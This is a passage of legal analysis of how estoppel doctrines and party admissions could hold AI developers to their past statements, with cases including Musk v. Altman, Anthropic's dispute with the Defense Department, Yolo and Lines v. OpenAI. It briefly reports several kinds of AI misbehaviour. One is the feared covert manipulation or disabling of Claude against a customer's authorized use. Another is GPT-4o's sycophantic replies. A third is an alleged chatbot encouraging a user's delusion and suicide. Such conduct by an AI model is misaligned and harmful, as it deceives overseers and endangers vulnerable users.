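Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a separate concurrence, did not question the doctrine's foundation but doubted that judges should ever use it against someone whose bankruptcy is still open. If Keathley won damages, his creditors might get interest or earlier repayment, so blocking his suit hurt the people the rule was meant to protect and gave the construction company a windfall. The bankruptcy court could instead deal with dishonesty by imposing sanctions, changing the repayment plan or referring a debtor to prosecutors for perjury. She also wrote that judges should weigh all the circumstances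 in every judicial estoppel case, not only in bankruptcy.

Her concern about windfalls applies less when a company has used contradictory arguments to escape liability. If a judge holds a developer to its earlier position, an injured person benefits but still has to prove the rest of the case.

Kuney (2026), in *Keathley v. Buddy Ayers Construction*, relayed a suggestion by the bankruptcy columnist Bill Rochelle that the Court "may have killed judicial estoppel in bankruptcy and everywhere." That seems premature. Jackson described her holding as narrow, only two justices questioned the doctrine's foundation, and lower courts still have their own precedents to follow. But the ruling makes outcomes harder to predict, because a judge who must weigh every circumstance has more room to excuse a contradiction.

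### When a statement to an agency counts

AI developers make many of their formal statements to agencies, and judicial estoppel can apply to some of these even though they aren't made in court. In *Rissetto v. Plumbers and Steamfitters Local 343* (9th Cir. 1996), a bookkeeper had claimed workers' compensation after a fall. She received benefits on the basis that she was unable to work, under a settlement that the state's compensation appeals board approved. She then sued her employer for age discrimination, which required her to show that she had been doing her job satisfactorily. The Ninth Circuit held her to her earlier position. It knew of no case in which a court had refused to apply the doctrine merely because the earlier proceeding was administrative.

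California's state courts use a similar test. The law firm Reed Smith (1999) listed its five elements, citing a decision called Jackson. The same party must have taken two positions in judicial or "quasi-judicial" proceedings and succeeded with the first. The positions must be totally inconsistent, and the first must not have resulted from ignorance, fraud or mistake. In a quasi-judicial proceeding, someone other than a judge decides a dispute roughly as a judge would.

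Judicial estoppel can apply to a position that succeeded in private arbitration. In *DotConnectAfrica Trust v. Internet Corporation for Assigned Names & Numbers*, decided by the California Court of Appeal in 2021, DotConnectAfrica wanted the right to run the .africa internet domain. It persuaded arbitrators to give it certain procedural advantages by arguing that it could not sue in court. When it failed to get the domain, it sued anyway, and the court held that judicial estoppel barred the suit.

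Most of what developers tell agencies would not meet these tests. When a developer comments on a proposed regulation or sends a risk report to a state office, it is not asking anyone to decide a dispute. It would be different if an agency held a hearing on whether a developer had broken a rule and ruled for the developer because of what the developer had said about its safeguards.

Even then, two statements that sound contradictory may be compatible because they answer different legal questions. Carolyn Cleveland, the plaintiff in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cleveland v. Policy Management Systems Corp.* (1999), had a stroke, returned to her job and was fired three months later. She told the Social Security Administration that she was unable to work, and it awarded her disability benefits. She also sued her former employer for disability discrimination, which required her to show that she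 could do the essential parts of her job, at least with reasonable help. The Fifth Circuit presumed that her benefits claim ruled out the lawsuit.

The Supreme Court disagreed. The agency did not consider whether an applicant could work if an employer gave her more time or training, so Cleveland's claim that she was unable to work could be true even if she could work with that help. The agency also relied on simplified presumptions to process more than 2.5 million claims a year, and a person's condition could change between the two statements. But Cleveland still had to explain her sworn statement to the agency well enough for a reasonable juror to conclude that, even if it was true or she had believed it in good faith, she could do the job.

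Justice Stephen Breyer distinguished Cleveland's case from those in which a party contradicts itself about a plain fact, such as whether a traffic light was red or green, and left the law on those cases unchanged. The claim "Our chatbot is not a medical device" resembles Cleveland's statement, because its meaning depends on how a particular statute defines a medical device. "We tested the chatbot on 5,000 patients" is closer to a statement about the color of a traffic light. If a developer had won an agency ruling with that figure, it would struggle to justify telling a later court that it had tested nobody.

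### Stuart Russell and the extinction warning

In Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its founding promises, OpenAI moved to exclude the testimony of Stuart Russell, whom Musk had hired as an expert on AI safety. The Decoder reported that the motion called Russell a "prominent AI doomer" who had made a career of warning that AI might kill off humanity. Altman had signed the same extinction warning as Russell, so the motion at first looks like an obvious case for judicial estoppel. The Midas Project, a campaign group that OpenAI had earlier subpoenaed in the case, accused the company of opportunism.

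Judicial estoppel does not apply, because Altman signed the warning outside court. No judge had accepted it, so OpenAI's lawyers could contradict it without making it appear that a court had been misled. For the same reason, the doctrine would not cover an interview or a blog post. OpenAI could also argue that Altman's signature expressed his own opinion, not a legal position of the company.

OpenAI would probably also deny that there was a contradiction, since a risk can deserve governments' attention and still not belong in a jury trial about a charity. Expert testimony has to rest on reliable methods, and a judge may exclude it if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Neither rule applies to an open letter. This answer supports the motion's arguments about evidence well, but it supports the insults less well, because it is hard to see why a warning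 that was responsible for Altman to sign would be "alarmist" coming from Russell.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted only part of OpenAI's request in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (March 25, 2026). She found Russell well qualified after nearly fifty years of studying AI. She let him tell the jury that AI is a powerful technology, that it presents substantial risks without more work on understanding and controlling it, and that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) despite those risks. She rejected OpenAI's argument that his opinions were irrelevant because he had not examined the company's safety practices.

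The judge excluded Russell's opinion that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately. His report had cited other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction, and Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt them as his own. The judge wrote that an expert cannot merely repeat what others have said, and that such unsupported figures could prejudice the jury.

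The judge made her ruling stricter during the trial. The Mendocino Voice (2026) described an argument on April 30 over a slide that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had prepared for Russell's testimony. Molo said the judge had barred only numerical estimates, so Russell could still mention the risk of a catastrophe. The judge replied that Russell could not discuss a catastrophic or extinction event at all, because the trial was about breach of charitable trust. When Molo said it was ironic for OpenAI to block such testimony, she said it was also ironic that Musk was developing the same technology.

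Gonzalez Rogers acknowledged that "there are risks" and added that a federal court might one day hold a trial on whether AI had damaged humanity, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). On May 4, Russell testified to jurors about cybersecurity threats, AI systems that do not behave as their makers intend, and the pressure to win the race to AGI. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes him describing a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety".

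OpenAI won on a different issue, the timing of Musk's lawsuit. An advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal.

OpenAI's motion could still matter in a later lawsuit because the company took a position in court and partly won, but that position is narrow. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted that this expert should not repeat extinction estimates he had not analyzed, and that a trial about a charity should not turn into one about AI safety. If OpenAI later asked a court to keep its research secret and offered an expert who recited other people's extinction estimates, its opponent could fairly object that OpenAI had persuaded her to exclude the same kind of evidence.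 If OpenAI merely told a court that advanced AI could be catastrophic, the inconsistency would probably not be clear enough for estoppel.

### A chatbot as a service, then as a product

A developer might be more exposed to judicial estoppel if it argued in one case that its chatbot was a service and in another that it was a product. In most states, a company that sells a defective product can be strictly liable for injuries, even if it was not careless. A company that provides a service is usually liable only if it was careless. A developer facing a strict liability claim therefore has a reason to call its chatbot a service. But in some states, a product liability statute replaces ordinary negligence claims about harm from products, so a developer facing a negligence claim there may prefer to call the same chatbot a product.

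Suppose a family sues a developer for strict liability after its chatbot gives their son dangerous medical advice. The developer argues that the chatbot is a service, and the judge dismisses the case for that reason. Two years later, a second family sues in another state over similar advice from the same chatbot, this time for negligence. The developer now argues that the chatbot is a product and that the second state's statute therefore bars the claim.

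The second judge would start by comparing the two arguments. If the developer had told the first judge that "product" in that state's law meant only a physical object, and now argues that the second state's statute also covers software, the two positions are consistent under the reasoning of Cleveland because they interpret different laws. But if it had told the first judge that its staff continually adapt the chatbot to each user, and now says that it supplies identical finished software to everyone, it has given conflicting descriptions of the same thing, which no difference between the statutes would reconcile.

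The judge would then look at how the first case ended. In the example, the developer plainly succeeded, but the answer would differ if the case had ended in other ways.

| How the first case ended | Did the developer prevail on "service"? |
|---|---|
| The judge dismissed it because the chatbot was a service | Yes |
| The judge dismissed it because the family sued too late | Probably not, since the judge did not need the argument |
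| The judge rejected the argument | No, and the developer may try the opposite one |
| The developer paid the family to drop the case | Usually not, since no judge accepted the argument |
| A judge approved a settlement that treated the chatbot as a service | Possibly, as in New Hampshire v. Maine |
| An appeals court reversed the dismissal | No |

Changing positions would give the developer an advantage, since it avoided strict liability by arguing that it provided a service and would now avoid a negligence claim by arguing that it sold a product. It could hardly call the first argument a mistake, because its lawyers chose it deliberately. It would have a better excuse if the law had changed since then, for example if the first state's highest court had ruled that chatbots are products.

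The second family could raise all this even though it had no connection with the first case, at least as long as Thomas's view remains a minority one. Courts differ on which version of the rule applies. The Ninth Circuit held in Rissetto that federal courts should use federal law on judicial estoppel even when state law governs the underlying claim, because each court has an interest in protecting itself from manipulation. Some other federal courts use state law instead.

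If the judge applied the doctrine, the developer would lose only its argument about the statute. The family would still have to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. A well-advised developer could also avoid estoppel by arguing only about the wording of each statute and saying as little as possible about how its chatbot works.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

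In its 2026 dispute with the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), Anthropic described the limits of its own models to a court and won. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans because it did not believe Claude was safe for those uses. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department designated the company a "supply chain risk".

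Anthropic sued in California, and on March 26 Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects a party while its case continues. Suppose Anthropic later sold Claude for use in autonomous weapons, a bystander was hurt, and the company told a court that Claude had been fit for that use. The bystander might want to hold Anthropic to what it had told Lin.

That would probably fail, because Lin did not adopt Anthropic's view of what Claude could safely do. In *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she described the disagreement over safe military uses and wrote that this "public policy question is not for this Court to answer". She ruled for Anthropic because the government appeared to be punishing it for public criticism and had probably broken procurement law. Her order left the department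 free to stop using Claude. Anthropic could therefore have won the same injunction even if its fears about autonomous weapons had been exaggerated.

The passage of time would also help Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that some uses were beyond what "today's technology" could do safely and reliably. A company can say that its current model is not ready for a task and later say, without contradiction, that a newer model is.

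Lin accepted, at least provisionally, that Anthropic's insistence on limits gave the department no legitimate reason to suspect it of sabotage. If Anthropic told another court that it had always planned to disable Claude secretly whenever a military customer crossed its limits, judicial estoppel would be a more serious possibility. But the government appealed the injunction, and a win overturned on appeal would no longer count. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the California court went further in the summer of 2026 and found that the department had acted illegally.

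Anthropic lost a parallel case in Washington, D.C. In its brief, Anthropic (2026) explained that the department had made two designations under two statutes, so each needed its own challenge. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the judges asked in particular whether the "black box" nature of Anthropic's systems justified the designation. On September 25, they ruled for the department by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized. Because Anthropic lost, its statements to those judges about its models cannot estop it later.

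The department did win in Washington, so an opponent might try to hold it to its position if it ever wanted to buy Claude again. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude presented a national security risk. The majority was deciding whether the department had good enough reasons, and did not itself find Claude dangerous. Courts are also reluctant to estop governments. In New Hampshire v. Maine, Ginsburg distinguished the boundary dispute from cases in which a government changes its position because public policy or the facts have changed. A new administration that wanted to use Claude could cite either reason.

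## Promissory estoppel and promises that others relied on

Judicial estoppel covers only positions that a court has accepted, and developers make most of their safety pledges outside court. Promissory estoppel can apply to a pledge in a blog post, an email or a phone call, but only someone who acted on the pledge can invoke it.

A contract normally requires an exchange, in which each side gives or promises something for what it gets. If a company makes a promise and asks for nothing in return, there is usually no contract to break. Judges nevertheless enforced some of these promises when people had relied on them. The legal scholar Samuel Williston coined the term promissory estoppel for such cases in 1920, according to H2O's *Promissory estoppel*, a chapter in an online casebook. Courts later applied the doctrine to business dealings, although some lawyers had expected it to cover only gifts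 to relatives and charities.

### The elements

American courts usually start from section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under section 90, as reproduced in H2O's *Restatement (2d) 90 Promise Reasonably Inducing Action or Forbearance*, a promise is binding if the person who made it should reasonably have expected it to lead the recipient or "a third person" to act or refrain from acting, if it did so, and if "injustice can be avoided only by enforcement of the promise". Judges may limit the remedy "as justice requires", so a claimant might recover the money it spent because of the promise but not the profits it had hoped to make.

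California courts usually require a clear promise, reliance on it, proof that the reliance was reasonable and foreseeable, and resulting harm. They can limit the remedy in the same way. English courts generally allow promissory estoppel only as a defense, while Australian courts have also allowed claims based on it.

The California Supreme Court applied section 90 in *Drennan v. Star Paving Co.* in 1958. Star Paving had quoted an exact price for paving work to a general contractor, knowing that the contractor might use it in a bid for a larger job. The contractor did so, and Star Paving then refused to do the work at that price. They had no contract, because the contractor had not yet accepted the offer. The court held that Star Paving could not withdraw its offer once the contractor had relied on it, and that Star Paving owed damages.

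Courts in California, Michigan and Minnesota require a promise to be clear, although Section 90 does not. Public pledges by companies often fail that test.

### Promises to keep factories open

In 1977, many people in Youngstown, Ohio, suspected that United States Steel was about to close its two old mills there, which employed about 3,500 people. On September 1, the local superintendent, William Ashton, responded to the rumors over an internal telephone hot line. He told workers that there were "no immediate plans" to shut the mills permanently, but that their future was "absolutely dependent upon their being profit-makers". In April 1978, a company representative told the press that management had repeatedly said the mills would stay open if they became profitable, and that they now were. In June 1979, the chairman, David Roderick, said on television that the company had no plans to close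 them.

Nobody disputed in court that the workers had responded. They worked harder, and their unions accepted combined jobs and unpopular shifts. LeRoy Benson considered looking for another job, but his foreman told him that he had a secure future at the mill, so he stayed and bought a home. Frank Georges bought a house on November 27, 1979, and heard on the car radio as he drove home from the bank that the mills would close.

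The unions sued to keep the mills open. The trial judge rejected promissory estoppel because he found that there was no definite promise to keep the mills open if they made money, that the speakers were employees and public relations staff, not company officers, and that the mills had not become profitable. In *Local 1330, United Steel Workers of America v. United States Steel Corporation*, Chief Judge Edwards (1980) upheld the decision for the Sixth Circuit on the last ground alone.

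The answer depended on what "profitable" meant. The mills' projected revenue for 1980 exceeded their variable costs, such as materials, by $32.4 million. The unions pointed out that local managers had used this measure to set goals for the workers and announce success. But once the company subtracted its other costs, it projected a loss of $9.4 million. The trial judge would not replace the company's definition with his own, and the unions had not shown that the board acted in bad faith. Edwards agreed that the workers should have understood the promise according to normal corporate accounting.

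A similar problem would arise with the Seoul commitments, because each developer sets its own risk thresholds. A court that followed Edwards would probably accept a developer's judgment that a risk was low enough, unless someone could show bad faith. A developer that had published a precise definition would find it harder to dispute what its commitment meant. The Youngstown judge said he might have had to choose between the two meanings of "profit" if the word had appeared in a written contract.

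Ypsilanti Township in Michigan had given up something more measurable when it granted General Motors (GM) tax breaks for its Willow Run plant. One of them, in 1988, halved the tax on a $75 million investment for twelve years. At a public hearing on GM's application for that tax break, the plant manager, Harvey Williams, read a prepared statement saying that with the new equipment and "favorable market demand", Willow Run could "continue production and maintain continuous employment for our employees". In December 1991, GM announced that it would move the work to Texas.

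A trial judge found that Williams had made a promise and ordered GM not to move production of the cars. The judge wrote that GM had "lulled" local people into giving up millions of tax dollars and could not now desert 4,500 workers just because it might build the same cars more cheaply elsewhere.

The Michigan Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *Ypsilanti Township v. General Motors Corp.* (1993). It reasoned that companies seeking a tax break naturally talk about jobs, and that Michigan's statute required them to certify that a project was likely to create or preserve jobs. The judges read Williams's statement as a qualified expectation and described it as the kind of hyperbole a company would use to get the tax break. They cited the Youngstown case in support, although Edwards had not decided whether U.S. Steel's statements amounted to a promise.

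The court added that the township could not reasonably have relied on Williams even if he had made a promise. Several speakers at the hearing had complained that GM was not committing itself to stay. One man with eighteen years' service said he wanted GM to stay another twelve so that he could retire, "but they are not promising anything". No board member contradicted him, and the board then approved the tax break unanimously without asking for a commitment.

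Michigan law did hold businesses to some of their assurances, however. In the same year, the Michigan Supreme Court reinstated a jury verdict for two dairy farmers in *State Bank of Standish v. Curry*. The farmers had borrowed from the bank every year since 1975, and the court found enough evidence that the bank had made them a clear and definite promise. A bank's assurance to a couple whose farm it has financed for a decade is easier to treat as a promise than a manager's speech at a public hearing.

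### Promises to one person

In 1982, Dan Cohen, who was associated with a candidate for governor of Minnesota, gave two newspapers court records about a rival candidate's past arrests. The reporters promised not to name him, but their editors overruled them and printed his name. His employer fired him the same day. A jury awarded him $200,000 in compensation.

The Minnesota Supreme Court at first threw out the award. It concluded that Cohen and the reporters had not intended to make a legally binding contract, and that enforcing the promise through promissory estoppel would violate the First Amendment. In 1991, the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed on the First Amendment question because promissory estoppel applies to everyone and affects news reporting only incidentally. By the same reasoning, a developer could not easily use free speech as a defense for breaking a specific safety promise.

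When the case returned to Minnesota, Justice Simonett (1992), in *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co.*, restored the award on the basis of promissory estoppel, which Cohen had not pleaded. The reporters had made a clear promise and meant Cohen to rely on it, and he had done so to his detriment by handing over the records. The remaining issue was whether the court had to enforce the promise to prevent an injustice. Simonett relied heavily on testimony from the newspapers' own editors, who agreed that newspapers should generally keep such promises and said they had never broken another one. A developer that has publicly stressed how seriously it takes its commitments would give a claimant similar evidence.

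Cecilia Barnes also received a promise from a particular person, Yahoo's director of communications. Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, with nude pictures, on a Yahoo site. The director told Barnes by phone that she would personally see to their removal. The profiles stayed up, and Barnes sued.

### Why a promise can escape Section 230

Yahoo relied on Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. As a result, people generally cannot sue a website for defamation over a user's post, or for deciding not to remove it.

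In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 blocked Barnes's claim for negligent undertaking, which means carelessly performing a protective task that one took on voluntarily. The claim was blocked because the task was removing content, which is part of a publisher's job. Her promissory estoppel claim could proceed because Yahoo's duty came only from its promise to act on her complaint.

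The judges reasoned that a company that makes a promise it means to be enforceable has "implicitly agreed" to give up some of its protection, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's summary, *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc.* They considered how Yahoo's words would appear to others, not what its director privately intended. They added that a company can easily avoid liability by stating that it does not intend to be bound. The law professor Daniel Solove worried that companies would therefore weaken their promises to remove harmful material, according to Harvard's JOLT Digest. AI developers have the same incentive to add disclaimers to their safety frameworks.

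The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar Barnes's promissory estoppel claim, but it did not decide whether she should win. After the case returned to the trial court, the law firm Proskauer (2009) warned website operators not to let employees make promises they cannot keep.

Section 230 is less relevant to most AI safety claims, because a developer's own statements are not information from someone else. A chatbot's answers may not be either, since the developer's system writes them. The statute matters more if a developer hosts material that its users post, such as a public gallery of AI-generated images. If the developer promised a particular victim that it would take down a fake picture of her, she could cite Barnes.

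### The Yolo case

In 2024, the Ninth Circuit applied the Barnes reasoning to a company's general statements to its users. Yolo was an anonymous messaging extension for Snapchat that was popular with teenagers. It told new users that it would ban people for "inappropriate usage" and reveal the identity of anyone who sent harassing messages. Carson Bride, a teenager, received a stream of humiliating messages and searched without success for a way to identify the senders. He died by suicide in June 2020. His family and three other young users sued. They alleged that Yolo, which had ten million active users and at most ten employees, had never carried out its threats to abusers.

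The plaintiffs in *The Estate of Carson Bride v. Yolo Technologies, Inc.* did not plead promissory estoppel. Their surviving claims were for misrepresentation, meaning they accused Yolo of making false statements they had relied on. Judge Siler (2024) held that Section 230 did not block those claims, because the duty again came from what the company had said. He wrote that Section 230 "does not immunize [companies] from breaking their promises". He upheld the dismissal of the product liability claims because, in his view, they would have made Yolo liable for its users' messages.

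Siler was ruling only on a motion to dismiss, and he acknowledged that Yolo might later argue that its statements were warnings to bullies rather than promises to victims. But Yolo stopped defending the case, which normally allows a plaintiff to win by default.

The plaintiffs still lost in May 2026, when Judge Fred Slaughter refused for the second time to grant them a default judgment and dismissed the case. He did not let them renew their motions for a third time (Bloomberg Law, *Anonymous Messaging App Escapes Deceptive Ad Suit Over Bullying*, 2026). In rulings quoted in *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up Section 230* (Goldman, 2026), he found terms like "harassing" and "inappropriate usage" too subjective to enforce. He also found that victims could not justifiably treat Yolo's threats as promises to themselves, because Yolo had used "you" to address bullies.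 He contrasted Yolo's statements with a claim like "this moisturizer is oil-free", whose truth does not depend on how someone else behaves.

Law professor Eric Goldman thinks the appeals court gave the families false hope. He had criticized its 2024 decision in a post, *When It Comes to Section 230, the Ninth Circuit is a Chaos Agent*, arguing that nearly any plaintiff could now get around Section 230 by quoting a website's statements about itself. The dismissal supports his complaint that weak cases will use up everyone's time and money. It does not show that Siler misread the statute, because the outcome could have been different for a company that, unlike Yolo, had made a clear promise to its victims.

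An AI developer's announcement that "we ban people who misuse our models" would have the same weaknesses as Yolo's threats. A statement like "We delete your conversations after 30 days" would avoid them because it is addressed to the user and sets a definite period.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk's litigation against OpenAI is the main attempt so far to enforce an AI developer's founding promises. He first sued in San Francisco Superior Court on February 29, 2024. Of the five claims in his complaint, *Musk v. Altman* (2024), the second was promissory estoppel, and the others were breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty (a duty of loyalty), unfair competition, and a demand for a financial accounting.

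Musk alleged that he, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" in 2015. The alleged agreement was that OpenAI would be a nonprofit that developed AGI for the benefit of humanity and shared its technology openly unless safety considerations weighed against doing so. Musk said he relied on this agreement when he provided most of OpenAI's funding in its first several years and recruited leading scientists. He accused OpenAI of breaking it in 2023 by keeping GPT-4's design secret and effectively making the model Microsoft's property.

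Reliance was the strongest part of Musk's claim against OpenAI, because few people have spent so much money on a developer's mission. The promise was less clear. Musk's complaint did not describe a single signed contract containing the whole agreement, and he cited OpenAI's certificate of incorporation as one record of it. The certificate stated that the company "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and the words "seek to" and "when applicable" leave OpenAI considerable freedom. Its statement that the organization was "not organized for the private gain of any person" is much firmer. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "frivolous" and the allegations fictitious, according to Fortune (2024).

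Musk dropped the state case in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court on August 5. The federal complaint, also titled *Musk v. Altman* (2024), had fifteen claims but no longer included promissory estoppel. Its first claim was promissory fraud, which is harder to prove than promissory estoppel because the plaintiff must show that the speaker had no intention of keeping the promise when making it. Musk also claimed breach of contract, false advertising and racketeering.

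By the trial in spring 2026, the dispute centered on breach of charitable trust, which is the misuse of property given for a charitable purpose. Musk's August 2024 complaint had fifteen claims, but this was not one of them. The new claim let him focus on the purpose of his donations to OpenAI, so he had less need to prove that Altman had made him a clear personal promise.

Musk lost his $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 and said he would appeal (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The ruling was only that he had sued too late, so neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. No court ruled on the promissory estoppel claim either, because Musk had dropped it two years earlier.

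Timing could be a problem for other claimants too. California generally allows two years to sue over a broken oral promise and four years for a written one. If a developer weakens a safety pledge in small steps, each with its own explanation, it may be hard to tell when the developer broke the promise and how long a claimant has left to sue.

### Who could enforce a safety pledge

A member of the public would usually have the weakest claim because she would not have relied on the promise. Section 90 allows a third person to rely on a promise made to someone else, such as the Seoul commitments to governments, but only if the developer had reason to expect that reliance. A person who chose a chatbot because its maker promised outside testing could point to that choice as reliance. She would still have to show that her choice led to the harm and that the promise was clearer than Yolo's.

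A donor is in a better position if the charity promised to use the money in a particular way, because the gift itself is the reliance. Section 90's special rule for charities mainly helps the charity, since a pledge to donate can be binding even if the charity did nothing because of it. A donor who feels betrayed has to use the ordinary rule. Someone who gave $1 million after a nonprofit lab wrote "we will spend this only on safety research" would have a much clearer promise than Musk had. If the lab spent the money on a commercial product, a judge could order it to return the gift.

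An employee's claim would depend on what the developer told her while recruiting her. Suppose a researcher leaves a secure university job because a developer's letter promises her team a tenth of the developer's computing power for three years. The promise is specific, and her reliance on it is substantial and easy to foresee. If she had only read on the developer's website that safety was a priority, she would resemble the Youngstown workers, who gave up other opportunities and still lost. The developer would also argue that she could not count on the arrangement lasting, because most American employers can dismiss employees or change their duties at any time. If she won, she would be more likely to recover lost earnings and moving costs than to get the computing power.

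Ypsilanti is the closest precedent for a government that held back from regulating because companies had made voluntary commitments. The township knew how much tax it had given up, but a legislature that postponed a bill would struggle to put a value on the delay. Because the legislature could still pass the bill, a judge might also doubt that enforcing the promise was the only way to avoid injustice. A developer could cite the tentative wording of the White House commitments as evidence that officials knew they were not binding, just as GM could cite the complaints at the township's hearing. A city that wanted an enforceable promise in exchange for a tax break on a data center would do better to put the promise in a contract.

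### A business customer's claim, step by step

A business customer usually has the best chance of succeeding with a promissory estoppel claim, because it deals with the developer directly and can document what it spent. Suppose an online tutoring company that serves schools is choosing between two AI developers in mid-2026 and worries about how a chatbot might respond to distressed children. A vice president at one developer emails: "Until the end of 2028, we will not switch your service to a new model unless an outside lab has tested it with simulated child users."

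The tutoring company turns down the other developer, which had offered similar testing, and spends $300,000 adapting its software. It signs no long-term contract and pays by the month. At the end of 2026, the developer switches the service to a model that no outside lab has tested. Teachers report harmful replies, so the tutoring company suspends the service and moves to the developer it had turned down.

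The promise is clear because it names an action, a condition and an end date. The developer might object that "tested" could mean many things, but the judge would not have to decide how much testing was enough, because no outside lab had done any. The reliance was foreseeable because the vice president was writing to a buyer who was comparing suppliers. The company can prove that it relied on the email if its records show that it chose the developer because of the promised testing. The claim fails if the records show that the company had already chosen the developer for its lower price.

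The hardest element to prove would be reasonable reliance. If the developer's standard terms allowed it to change models at any time, the developer would argue that the company should have negotiated a contract, as the Ypsilanti board could have done. The company would answer that a senior executive had given it a specific assurance about this risk. If the standard terms also said they were the entire agreement between the two sides, many judges would side with the developer. Courts also generally refuse to apply promissory estoppel when a valid contract already covers the same issue.

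If the company won, the judge would have to decide how to measure its loss. Suppose the company can reuse $100,000 of its software work with the rival's model, but the other $200,000 is wasted. The rival also now charges $60,000 a year more than it had offered, which adds $120,000 over the two remaining years. An award of $320,000 would put the company roughly where it would have been if it had never relied on the email.

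The company might instead ask for the $900,000 in profit it had expected to make by the end of 2028. If it proved those profits with reasonable certainty, the judge could award them, minus whatever the company could still earn with the rival. In Cohen's case, Simonett upheld damages the jury calculated under the ordinary rules for breach of contract. But section 90 lets judges limit the remedy, so the developer would have a good argument for paying only $320,000. The developer could not owe both sums in full, because the company would have had to spend the money on its software to earn the profits. An order to test the model would not help the company much once it had left.

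If the vice president had written "we aim to have outside labs test new models", the claim would probably fail at the first element. Even with the stronger wording, the parents of a child who received a harmful reply could not use promissory estoppel if they had never heard of the email. They would need another claim, such as negligence, where the email might be evidence.

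## Past statements as evidence of knowledge and as a source of duty

If the parents in the tutoring example sue the developer for negligence, they can show the vice president's email to the jury, even if they first read it after their child was hurt.

### How a company's own words reach a jury

Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it asserts, mainly because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows a party's own statement to be used against it, since a party cannot object that it had no chance to cross-examine itself. Lawyers call such a statement a party admission, even when it is a boast rather than a confession. Unlike estoppel, the rule does not require anyone to have relied on the statement or any court to have accepted it.

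A company speaks through people, so the rule specifies whose statements count as the company's own. A chief executive's public comments about the company's models normally do. So does an engineer's message to a colleague about a failed safety test, because the rule covers what employees say about their own work while employed. A former employee's criticism does not count unless the company adopted it.

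California's state courts are stricter about admitting employees' statements against their employer. Under section 1222 of the state's Evidence Code, the employer must have authorized the person to speak for it on that subject. A chief executive usually has that authority, but the engineer may not. If the engineer's message reached the chief executive, the plaintiff could still offer it to show that the executive had been warned, whether or not the warning was right. A statement used that way is not hearsay.

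A company may dispute a party admission. An executive can tell the jury that he was exaggerating or has changed his mind, and the jury may believe him. But facts that a company admits in its pleadings bind it unless the judge allows an amendment. If a developer's formal answer to a complaint concedes that it released a model on May 13, the plaintiff no longer has to prove the date, and the developer cannot contest it. These admissions cover facts but generally not legal conclusions. OpenAI's court filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), but that phrase would probably not settle whether product liability law applies.

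A judge can also keep a party admission from the jury if it is irrelevant, as a warning about human extinction would be in a dispute over a chatbot's bad tax advice. A judge may exclude even relevant evidence under federal Rule 403, the rule on unfair prejudice that helped to limit Stuart Russell's testimony in Musk's case. California has a similar rule.

### What OpenAI's statements could prove in Lines v. OpenAI

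A plaintiff in a negligence case must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Companies have to guard only against dangers that a reasonable company would foresee, so a company's earlier warning can help show that a danger was foreseeable. The warning can also show notice, meaning that the company itself knew of the danger. If the company has described a safeguard, that description may show that a safer design was feasible.

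Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, is trying to use OpenAI's publications in all these ways. He alleges that in early 2025 ChatGPT, running the GPT-4o model, encouraged his delusion that he was Jesus Christ and then encouraged him to end his life. He took an overdose in late March and spent almost two weeks in the hospital. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, dated July 1, 2026, makes seven claims, including strict product liability and negligence.

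The dates of OpenAI's statements are a problem for Lines. On March 21, 2025, about a week before the overdose, the company published research that linked emotional use of ChatGPT to loneliness. This is good evidence that OpenAI knew some users were becoming attached to the chatbot, but much weaker evidence that it knew of a risk of psychosis. Most of the more damaging statements came after the overdose. On April 29, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". But the post was about an update released and withdrawn that month, so OpenAI can argue that it does not describe the version Lines used in March.

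In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" than in long ones. This statement is more useful to Lines because it describes a general weakness and he had been talking to ChatGPT for weeks. However, it only shows what the company knew in August, and Lines would need internal documents to show that its staff knew in March.

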